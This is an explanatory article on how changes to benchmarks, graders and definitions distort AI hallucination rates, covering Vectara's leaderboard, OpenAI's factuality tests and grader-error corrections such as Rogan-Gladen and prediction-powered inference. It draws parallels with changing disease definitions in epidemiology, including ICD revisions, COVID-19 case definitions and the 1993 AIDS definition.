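Vectara sells software that answers questions from a company's documents. Since 2023 it has also run a leaderboard for which each model summarizes the same set of articles. HHEM, a small model trained only for this task, scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarize.

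In 2024 Vectara moved the leaderboard from the first version of HHEM to HHEM-2.1. Vectara illustrates the difference with a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The passage doesn't mention a director or a writer, but the summary says that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. (Linklater did direct it, but he wrote it alone.) The summary scored 0.98 with the old grader and 0.26 with the new one, so with a cut-off of 0.5 its label changes from faithful to hallucinated.

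One example can't establish that the new grader raised every model's rate. The old grader could process only 512 tokens at once, or roughly 400 words, while the new leaderboard handles up to 4,096. A grader that can't process the end of an article may flag statements that the article supports, so the change could have lowered some models' rates.

The next change, in late 2025, was much larger. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new set covers ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and about half of the articles are complex texts such as technical manuals. Vectara also rewrote the prompt to tell the model not to infer anything or use outside knowledge, to limit the summary to 20 percent of the article's length, and to supply the exact sentence the model should use when declining.

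Vectara describes the new hallucination rates as "much higher than before". The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. The announcement doesn't list any model's old rate next to its new one, so readers can't tell from it how much GPT-5's rate, for example, had changed.

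Vectara attributes the rise to the longer and harder articles. Its breakdown supports this, since rates are higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally increase with article length. Longer summaries may be part of the reason, because HHEM gives one score to a whole summary, and a longer summary is more likely to fail. A summary one-fifth as long as a 32,000-token article is still several thousand words. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can at least check whether a model with a high rate also wrote more.

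The effect of the new prompt is harder to isolate because it arrived with the new articles. Running the old prompt on the new articles, even for a few models, would have separated the two effects. The announcement also gives no version number for the grader, Vectara's commercial version of HHEM, so readers can't rule out that the grader changed too.

Vectara's researchers have also developed another grader, FaithJudge, introduced in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). It is a general language model that grades with the help of human-annotated hallucinations. A separate leaderboard uses it for summaries, question answering and descriptions of data. "Vectara's hallucination rate" can therefore refer to several different numbers for the same model.

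### OpenAI's changing tests

OpenAI has changed its factuality tests more often than either leaderboard has changed its own. The table lists the main tests OpenAI reported with each release in system cards and announcements.

| Release | Questions or prompts | What OpenAI counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | SimpleQA and PersonQA | Wrong answers | o1 |
| GPT-5 | Representative ChatGPT prompts, FActScore, LongFact | False claims, and responses with a major error | GPT-4o and o3 |
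| GPT-5.2 | Representative ChatGPT prompts | False claims, and responses with a major error | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | False claims, and responses with any error | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | False claims, and responses with any error | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes prompts, and conversations in which users had flagged an error | False claims | GPT-5.3 Instant |

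Neighboring releases can be compared within each row because OpenAI retested the older model alongside the new one, but comparing figures from different rows is much less safe.

The clearest change in what is counted comes between o3 and GPT-5, where OpenAI's main results switch from short questions to claims in longer answers. o3 was measured both ways. It answered 33 percent of PersonQA questions wrongly, and 12.7 percent of its claims on ChatGPT prompts were false. For GPT-5, 4.5 percent of claims on ChatGPT prompts were false, a fall of 65 percent from o3. A reader who compared that 4.5 percent with o3's PersonQA result would instead calculate a fall of 86 percent.

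Another break comes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, when OpenAI switched from typical prompts to conversations that had already gone wrong. For whole responses, it also lowered the severity threshold from a major error to any error. Both changes should raise the rates, but any increase is hidden because OpenAI reported the later results as reductions relative to the previous model ("33 percent less likely"), not as rates. Reductions look comparable from one release to the next, so this break is easier to miss than a jump in a chart.

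The rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may also not be comparable, although the descriptions of the tests are nearly identical. In Aigazine's figures for December 2025, GPT-5 Thinking's rate per claim is three quarters lower than it was in August, probably because OpenAI had changed how it counted.

The results for GPT-5.5 Instant show how much depends on the prompts alone. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that collects evidence about companies' claims, OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims than the same model on conversations that users had flagged. "Half as many fabrications" would fairly summarize only the first result, and neither result describes ordinary use.

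### Why testers change benchmarks anyway

Changing a benchmark can break comparisons with earlier results, but a benchmark that never changes also becomes misleading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it and that questions about those evaluations' reliability are growing.

One reason to change a test set is that the best models' scores have clustered at the top of the leaderboard, which is partly why Vectara replaced its articles. With 1,000 articles, the difference between rates of 1 and 1.5 percent is five summaries, too few to tell much about which model is better. A harder set produces more errors and so separates the models more clearly, although the higher rates are a poorer guide to performance on easy, everyday requests.

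Published questions can also leak into training data. Artificial Analysis had released 600 questions, a tenth of the original AA-Omniscience. If a model would normally get 20 percent of questions wrong but has learned the published answers, its error rate falls to about 18 percent even if it does no better on the rest. Leaks tend to favor newer releases, because their training data are collected after the questions have been online for longer.

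Keeping the questions private prevents this but stops outsiders from checking them. As a compromise, Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the new questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so the sample is useful for checking the test. The close match also provides a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones before.

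Wrong answer keys are a further reason, and they become more serious as models improve. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 keys in AA-LCR, a test with 100 questions about long documents. If all 16 were plainly wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would have had an error rate of 16 percent. Wrong keys would account for a small share of the errors recorded for a weak model that actually misses 40 questions, but most of those recorded for a strong model that misses 4.

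Similar problems led Google researchers to publish a new version of SimpleQA in 2025. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions selected from the original 4,326. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, dealt with questions whose sources disagreed or whose answers were wrong, and revised the grading prompt. It is probably a better test, but because the names are similar, people may put scores from both in one column. Even for a single model, a difference between the two scores could come from the questions or the grader.

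Testers sometimes have to change graders. Artificial Analysis first replaced its AA-Omniscience grader because the old one was going out of service, and any tester who relies on another company's model can face the same problem. Testers can avoid it by keeping a copy of a grader that anyone can download, such as the open version of HHEM-2.1, but that copy will keep making the same mistakes.

These are good reasons, but changes can still mislead readers. With the new version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis announced that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model "widens from 3 points to 12". (Anyone can download an open-weights model, although the developer of the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet released its weights. Among models already available for download, the gap was 26 points.) The increase from 3 to 12 came mostly from changes to the Index,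 which had gained two new tests, lost others and switched to harder versions of several more, but readers could easily attribute it to the models.

### Keeping a record of changes

A tester can change a benchmark without misleading anyone by keeping a dated log of each change and its effect on models that were already on the leaderboard. Here is what such a log might contain for Heron 2, the invented model that gave 15 wrong answers to 100 questions:

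| Month | Change | Wrong answers | Questions | Error rate over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | First results | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| March | New grader version, all old answers regraded | 17 | 100 | 17% |
| June | 20 questions removed, all answered correctly by Heron 2 | 17 | 80 | 21% |

Heron 2 gave all of these answers in January. A reader who found the 15 percent rate in an old article and the 21 percent rate on the current leaderboard, but had not seen the log, would probably think that the developer had made the model worse. The log shows that the answers date from January, and that 2 points of the rise come from the change to the grader and 4 from the change to the questions. If the tester had made both changes at once in June, the log would show only the total.

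For example, Artificial Analysis keeps a precise record of how it runs HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Its methodology page names the grader and the exact version of OpenAI's code and data, and includes checksums (short codes that change if a file changes) to confirm the files. The company kept OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, even though newer models were available. This keeps its results comparable with OpenAI's, but GPT-4.1 is probably a weaker grader than the newer models.

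System cards can have change logs too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated list of changes, the first made six days after publication. OpenAI's older cards are less reliable as records. The online version of the o3 card is dated March 1, 2024, more than a year before the model came out, so sorting OpenAI's results by card date would put o3 in the wrong place.

A log should also record changes of name. Artificial Analysis used to call the main AA-Omniscience score the "AA-Omniscience Index" and now calls it the "Net Score", but its description of how the score works is the same. A reader who saw only the names might assume that the formula had changed, and would not know that the grader had changed twice.

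People who copy results into their own tables also need to keep the versions apart. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka maintains a gallery of models that includes their Intelligence Index scores. When the Index moved to version 5.0, he added the new scores and kept those from version 4.3.2 in separate fields, with the date he saved them. A model without a published score under the new version gets "N/A", even if it had one under the old version.

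## Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The comparisons so far take the grader's labels at face value, but graders miss some fabrications and flag some good answers. Two numbers describe how often they get it right:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real fabrications that the grader flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of good answers that the grader passes.

To estimate them, a tester has people label a sample of the responses and treats their labels as the truth. (Papers on grading often define both terms for correct answers instead of fabrications, which swaps the two names.)

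Suppose a model fabricates in 5 percent of its answers. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 are fabrications and 1,900 are good. Two invented graders label all of them:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fabrications flagged | Good answers flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 90 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 9.3% |
| Grader B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 80 of 100 | 57 of 1,900 | 6.9% |

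Both rates are too high because there are so many good answers that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than there are missed fabrications. More than half of Grader A's flags are false alarms. Replacing Grader A with Grader B would lower the measured fabrication rate by about a quarter, with no change in the answers.

Real changes look smaller than they are. If the true rate doubles to 10 percent, the rate Grader A reports rises by less than half, to 13.5 percent.

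### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive step by step. Let π be the true rate, *r* the reported rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The reported rate is made up of correctly flagged fabrications and false alarms:

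*r* = *Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For Grader A this is 0.0425/0.85, and for Grader B it is 0.0385/0.77. Both equal 5 percent, so the apparent improvement disappears.

The denominator is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags the same share of good answers as of fabrications. When *J* is 0, the reported rate contains no information about the true one. If a grader has the same error rates on two releases, the gap it reports between them is *J* times the true gap. Grader A reports a true gap of 5 percentage points as 4.25.

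Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader can also overstate low rates and understate high ones. Misses and false alarms cancel when the true rate is (1 − *Sp*)/(2 − *Se* − *Sp*), which is 33 percent for Grader A. A tester who checked Grader A on an old release that fabricated in a third of its answers would find the reported rate correct. For a new release that fabricates in 5 percent of its answers, the same grader would report nearly double the true rate.

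Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tried the correction on real hallucination rates. Four models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and a title counted as a hallucination if it was missing from the relevant catalog. In a sample of toy recommendations, a person found 51 percent of the titles missing, while a common text-matching rule found only 6 percent. Ravikumar therefore used a language model as the grader and estimated its error rates from 201 human labels.

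For toys, the correction widened the range across the four models from 49–61 percent to 44–65 percent, because it divides by *J*. For films, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Ravikumar blames the human-labeled sample, which contained only three invented film titles. Judging by the published figures, a more direct cause seems to be that the grader wrongly flagged one of the sample's 40 genuine films. That makes the estimated false-alarm rate 2.5 percent, which is higher than three of the models' reported rates.

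### How often graders disagree with people

FaithBench is a hard test for graders because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries popular graders had disagreed about. The best of twelve graders had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 58 percent, where guessing would give 50. The human annotators also disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, and it reached 0.75 on clear cases only after they discussed their disagreements. The human labels that testers treat as the truth therefore contain mistakes too.

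Tamber and colleagues improved on these results with FaithJudge, which shows the grading model other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the grading model, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations (a sensitivity of 81 percent) and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones (a specificity of 87 percent). Its balanced accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 69 percent for the best grader without such examples.

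FaithJudge's specificity depends on which summaries count as good. It also flagged 34 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign hallucination, and if all 84 count as good, its specificity falls to 79 percent.

Using these error rates to correct a rate for ordinary summaries would be a mistake, because ordinary summaries are easier to grade. With a specificity of 87 percent, the formula gives a negative rate whenever the reported rate is below 13 percent. The human-labeled sample has to resemble the responses whose rate the tester wants to correct.

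Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited a grader on its own material. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European cardiology guidelines from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. Over repeated runs it flagged 606 claims, which the researchers then checked by hand:

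| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 |
| Grader's error: the claim agreed with the guidelines | 235 |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 |
| Claim from a different edition of the guidelines | 37 |

Only 47 percent of the claims the grader flagged were true hallucinations, so Masimov and colleagues warn that trusting the grader would overstate the number detected about twofold.

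The grader also missed errors, so its false alarms don't mean that the overall fabrication rate was twice too high. A doctor reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the results imply that 3.2 percent of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. Adding the 284 confirmed hallucinations gives a true rate of about 4.9 percent of the claims that the grader either flagged or accepted. The grader's own rate was 4.1 percent, so its misses and false alarms roughly canceled out. The estimate is loose, since the uncertainty in the doctor's review allows a true rate from 2.5 to 8.4 percent, and one doctor made all the expert judgments.

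The researchers also had GPT-5.4 regrade all 606 flagged claims and 300 of the accepted ones. It upheld 383 of the flags and rejected 11 of the 300 accepted claims. If it rejected the same share of all accepted claims, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4 as the grader would have raised the reported rate from 4.1 to about 6 percent.

### When the grader errs more on one release

The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the effect of a grader's mistakes only if the sensitivity and specificity used are accurate for the responses being graded. Both can change between releases, because a new release may write longer answers than the last one or phrase things in a way that leads the grader to make more mistakes.

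Suppose two releases both fabricate in 5 percent of their answers, and Grader A's specificity is 0.95 on the old release but 0.92 on the new one. The measured rates are then 9.3 percent for the old release and 12.1 percent for the new one. If the tester corrects both with the old release's error rates, the results are 5 and 8.4 percent. The correction increases the false difference from 2.9 to 3.4 points because it divides by *J*. The difference would grow more with a worse grader.

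The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each release and estimate the grader's error rates separately for each release. With a specificity of 0.92, the new release's corrected rate is (0.121 + 0.92 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.92 − 1), or 5 percent. Edwards and colleagues recommend the same approach for medical studies that compare two groups.

There is some evidence that graders treat models differently. FaithJudge tends to flag too few summaries, and Tamber and colleagues found this especially noticeable for the Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models.

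The August 2026 grader upgrade at Artificial Analysis may be another case. The company chose the new grader for its strong agreement with human judgment and used it for AA-Omniscience and two other tests. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The update also included a new version of a banking test, so the change of grader may not explain the whole gain. If it does, it affected Muse Spark much more than most other models, and subtracting the average shift from every score wouldn't have made old and new results comparable.

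### Prediction-powered inference

A tester who has a human-labeled sample from each release doesn't need to estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses the sample to measure the grader's net error directly:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

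Suppose Grader A flags 9.3 percent of a release's 2,000 answers. People label a further 200 answers, chosen at random, and find 10 fabrications, while Grader A flags 19 of the same answers. The grader's rate on this sample is 4.5 points too high, so the corrected rate for the release is about 4.8 percent. The correction works even with a bad grader, but the result is less precise.

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

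corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample)

When λ is 1, this is the original method, and when λ is 0, it ignores the grader and uses only the human labels. The tester chooses the λ that makes the result most precise, so a useless grader gets a weight close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples the original method is already more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and that with the best λ no method can do better from the same data.

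Rogan–Gladen still has one advantage, which Lee and colleagues emphasize. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are stable, a tester can estimate them once and reuse them for a release with a different fabrication rate. The net error can't be reused this way, because it changes with the true rate. Grader A overstates a true rate of 10 percent by 3.5 points and a true rate of 5 percent by 4.25 points. A tester who subtracted 3.5 points from the reported rate of the second release would get 5.8 percent instead of 5.

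Reusing error rates is risky, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in a comparison where the true answers were known. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large graded the answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader was much worse at judging its answers (*J* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen).

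| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the result much worse. Estimating the error rates separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ identified the correct direction, but it overstated Gemma's lead threefold, and its interval excluded the true value.

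On mathematics questions, the grader's *J* didn't differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero. Fiedler advises testers to publish the grader's error rates for each model, and to weaken their claims when *J* is low or differs between models. This seems right, because no formula can make a comparison reliable when the grader can barely tell good answers from bad ones.

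### How much uncertainty the correction adds

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited number of human labels, so a corrected rate is less certain than the reported rate appears to be. Edwards and colleagues give this formula for the variance of the Rogan–Gladen result:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + π² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − π)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the grader labeled, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of fabrications and good answers in the human-labeled sample. When fabrications are rare, π² is tiny and the specificity term dominates, so the tester needs plenty of human-labeled good answers, not only fabrications.

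Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, or 5.3 percent. Correcting for the test's error rates lowers this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from zero to almost 10 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

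For Grader A, with a true rate of 5 percent, 2,000 machine-graded answers and a random sample of 200 human-labeled ones, the formulas from Chen and colleagues give these typical results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | 9.3% | ±1.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates known exactly | 5% | ±1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates estimated | 5% | ±3.9 |
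| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | ±3.4 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 5% | ±3.0 |
| PPI++ | 5% | ±2.4 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

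In this example the tester would do better to ignore the grader than to use it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

PPI++ improves only a little on the human labels alone. Without the grader, a tester would need about 320 human labels to match PPI++'s margin. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. That limit applies here, because Grader A judges 94.75 percent of the answers correctly and the model gets 95 percent of them right. It will often apply to the strongest new releases, because few graders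 are more accurate than those models.

The added uncertainty also makes it harder to show that a fabrication rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate that the grader would report, then lowers it to allow for chance and for the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. With Grader A, a limit of 5 percent becomes a reported rate of 9.3 percent. To keep the risk of passing a model that is over the limit to at most 5 percent, the tester must lower this to 8.2 percent if the grader's error rates are known exactly, and to 6.4 percent if they come from the 200 human labels. With the 6.4 percent threshold, a model would need a true rate of about 1.7 percent to have an even chance of passing.

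## How epidemiologists handle a changed case definition

In the marsh fever example, a clerk could apply the old definition to the new files and see that the disease hadn't spread. Epidemiologists do the same when they have the records. Otherwise they have to estimate the effect of the change from the counts alone, which requires stronger assumptions.

### Coding the same deaths twice

Health authorities classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization revises from time to time. In 1999, the United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for classifying deaths. The switch changed some of the rules for choosing the underlying cause, the one counted in the statistics when a death certificate lists several.

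Pneumonia, for example, often results from another illness. Under both revisions, coders don't select a condition as the cause of death if it is an obvious consequence of another one on the death certificate, but under ICD-10 they apply this rule to pneumonia much more widely. If a certificate lists a stroke and pneumonia, coders are more likely to attribute the death to the stroke under ICD-10.

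To measure such effects, statisticians run a bridge study. They take one year's certificates, already coded under the old revision, and code them again under the new one. The comparability ratio for cause *i* is

*C*ᵢ = deaths from cause *i* under the new revision / deaths from cause *i* under the old revision

American statisticians have published ratios like this since at least the switch from the fifth revision to the sixth, for which they used deaths from 1950. For the switch to ICD-10, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1,852,671 certificates from 1996, or 80 percent of that year's deaths. These are some of their results:

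| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.55 |
| Nephritis and related kidney disease | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.23 |
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.19 |
| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.01 |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.99 |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.83 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.70 |
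| Chronic and unspecified bronchitis | 2,320 | 913 | 0.39 |

Both columns cover the same people. Alzheimer's disease gained so many deaths because ICD-10 accepts any mention of Alzheimer's, while ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis and put phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Alzheimer's wasn't among the ten leading causes of death in the official ranking for 1996, but it was eighth under ICD-10.

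To compare death counts from before and after the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, statisticians multiply the old count by the comparability ratio. Recorded US deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 31 percent, from 91,871 in 1998 under ICD-9 to 63,686 in 1999 under ICD-10. Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144, so the fall after adjustment was about 0.7 percent.

A ratio measures only the net effect of the change. ICD-10 moved about 2 percent of the heart disease deaths, roughly 12,000, to other causes, but it also moved other deaths into heart disease, so the total fell by only 8,841. Large movements in both directions could cancel out and give a ratio of 1.

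The ratio can also go out of date. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as Alzheimer's rose by 6 percent, while those coded as presenile dementia rose by 32 percent, from 11,877 to 15,672. Since ICD-10 counts nearly all presenile dementia deaths as Alzheimer's, Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio for 1998 was at least 1.69. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 count would give a baseline that was too low, and Alzheimer's deaths would then appear to rise by about 9 percent in 1999 even if nothing had changed.

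The ratio can also differ between groups of people. For congenital malformations it was 0.85 for all ages combined but 0.91 among infants. The CDC warns that applying the ratios to figures for a particular age, race or sex may not be appropriate.

Finally, a ratio reflects how coders applied the new rules at the time. At first, coders using ICD-10 counted a crash as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that the vehicle had a motor, which gave a ratio of 0.85. American officials then decided that any vehicle accident on a road would count, and the ratio rose to 0.98.

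### Projecting back with a growth model

Double coding doesn't work if the old records lack information that the new definition requires. This was a problem with COVID-19 in China, where the authorities issued seven versions of the case definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020. Many people who fell ill early had never been tested, so there was no file to recode.

The first version of the case definition was narrow, requiring a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and a full genome sequence of the virus. Version 2 accepted a simpler laboratory test (PCR) and no longer required that antibiotics had failed. Version 4 accepted links to other affected areas and required fewer clinical signs. Version 5 let doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, count patients who had pneumonia on a chest scan but no laboratory test.

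Hubei began to use version 5 on February 12, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*. China reported 19,198 cases over that day and the next, almost a quarter of all the cases it had reported by May 10. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* treats this figure as an outlier.

Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated the effect of each change in definition from the growth in case counts. An uncontrolled epidemic tends to grow by a constant percentage each day. A looser definition makes the count jump but doesn't alter the growth rate afterward. Suppose cases double every week, from 100 in the first week to 200 in the second. Officials then loosen the definition, and the third week's count is 1,200.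 Steady growth would have given 400, so the new definition must include three times as many infections as the old one.

The full model also let the growth rate change on January 23, when Wuhan went into lockdown. It accounted for people who had fallen ill up to ten days before each change of definition and then qualified under the new one. Version 3 changed only how doctors classified severe cases, so the model did not include it.

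| Change of definition | Increase in the share of infections counted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 | 7.1 times | 4.8 to 10.9 |
| Version 2 to 4 | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 4.2 |
| Version 4 to 5 | 4.2 times | 2.6 to 7.3 |

Multiplied together, the three estimates imply that version 5 would have caught about 80 times as many infections as version 1. China had confirmed 55,508 cases by February 20. Tsang and colleagues estimate that it would have confirmed 232,000 (interval 161,000 to 359,000) if version 5 had applied from the start and there had been enough tests.

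The changes also made the epidemic seem to grow faster than it did, because each new definition included a larger share of infections. Cases in Wuhan before the lockdown seemed to double every 4.5 days, but the doubling time was 8.7 days after correcting for the changes.

These estimates assume that growth was steady apart from the lockdown. If the epidemic sped up in mid-January, or if testing increased, the model would attribute the faster growth in cases to the new definitions. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that more testing can have a similar effect on the curve. The model also assumes that each change had the same effect everywhere, although the new category in version 5 applied only in Hubei. The estimate for the rest of China (50,000 cases, compared with 13,000 reported) is therefore less convincing than the one for Wuhan (127,000, compared with 27,000).

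By contrast, the researchers in the social media study judged the differences between the earlier versions to be fairly minor and saw no abrupt changes in the daily counts when those versions came out. The model could still be right, because officials reported cases an average of 8.6 days after symptoms began, and a jump spread over many days is hard to see while cases are rising quickly. But the first two multipliers depend much more on the model than on anything visible in the reported counts.

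### Keeping to the old criteria

When a new definition only adds criteria, statisticians can keep counting the cases that meet the old ones. The United States widened its definition of AIDS in this way on January 1, 1993. Until then, a person with HIV counted as having AIDS only after developing an illness on a specified list. The new definition added three illnesses (pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer) and severe damage to the immune system, shown by a count of fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microliter of blood.

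Reported AIDS cases among adults and adolescents rose 111 percent, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993. But only 48,068 of the 1993 cases met the old criteria, 2 percent fewer than in 1992, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition*.

That 2 percent is also approximate. Once a clinic had reported someone based on a CD4 count, it had less reason to report an illness the person already had or developed later, so the old-criteria count left out some people who would have qualified under the old definition. Other cases may have raised the count, because health departments followed up some of the new cases and could have found old-criteria illnesses they would otherwise have missed.

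CDC later made a better estimate in *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*. For each person reported only because of a CD4 count, its statisticians estimated when an illness on the list would appear, using data on how the disease had progressed in other patients. The median wait was 19 months. They added these expected cases to the observed ones and corrected for delays in reporting. The result was 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3 percent.

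This estimate still includes people reported with the three added illnesses, because CDC lacked the data to predict when they would develop an illness in the old definition. They made up 4 percent of the estimated cases in 1992 and 8 percent in 1993. Leaving them out gives about 57,600 cases in 1992 and 57,000 in 1993, a fall of 1 percent. Some of them would eventually have met the old definition, but the epidemic hadn't doubled under either estimate.

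The small overall change also hid differences between groups. Estimated cases fell by 1 percent among gay and bisexual men, but rose by 8 percent among people who injected drugs and by 23 percent among people infected through heterosexual contact.

A wider definition can distort the figures twice, first by raising the count and then by making it fall. In 1993 many clinics were reporting a backlog of people who had met the new criteria for some time, and 56 percent of that year's reported cases dated from earlier years. As the backlog cleared, reports for the first nine months of 1994 fell 28 percent below those for the same months of 1993, though they were still far above 1992. A reader who knew about the change in January 1993 but not about the backlog might have thought that the epidemic was declining.

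### States that changed at different times

Before 2000, American death certificates missed many maternal deaths. These are deaths during pregnancy, or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy. A new standard certificate in 2003 added a checkbox asking whether a woman was pregnant or had been recently. States adopted it one by one between 2003 and 2017. Reported maternal death rates rose so much, and at such different times from state to state, that the federal government stopped publishing a national rate after 2007 and did not resume until the 2018 data.

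States adopted the checkbox at different times, which made the national trend hard to read but allowed researchers to correct it by comparing states. If one state adopts the checkbox and its rate rises from 10 to 20 deaths per 100,000 births, while the rate in a state without the checkbox rises from 10 to 11, the checkbox probably accounts for about 9 of the 10 additional recorded deaths. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023*, used a version designed for staggered changes.

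Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, took a related approach. They aligned the states by the year each adopted the checkbox and measured the jump in recorded maternal mortality at that point. They then predicted what the national trend would have been if every state had used the checkbox from 1999 on, and if none ever had.

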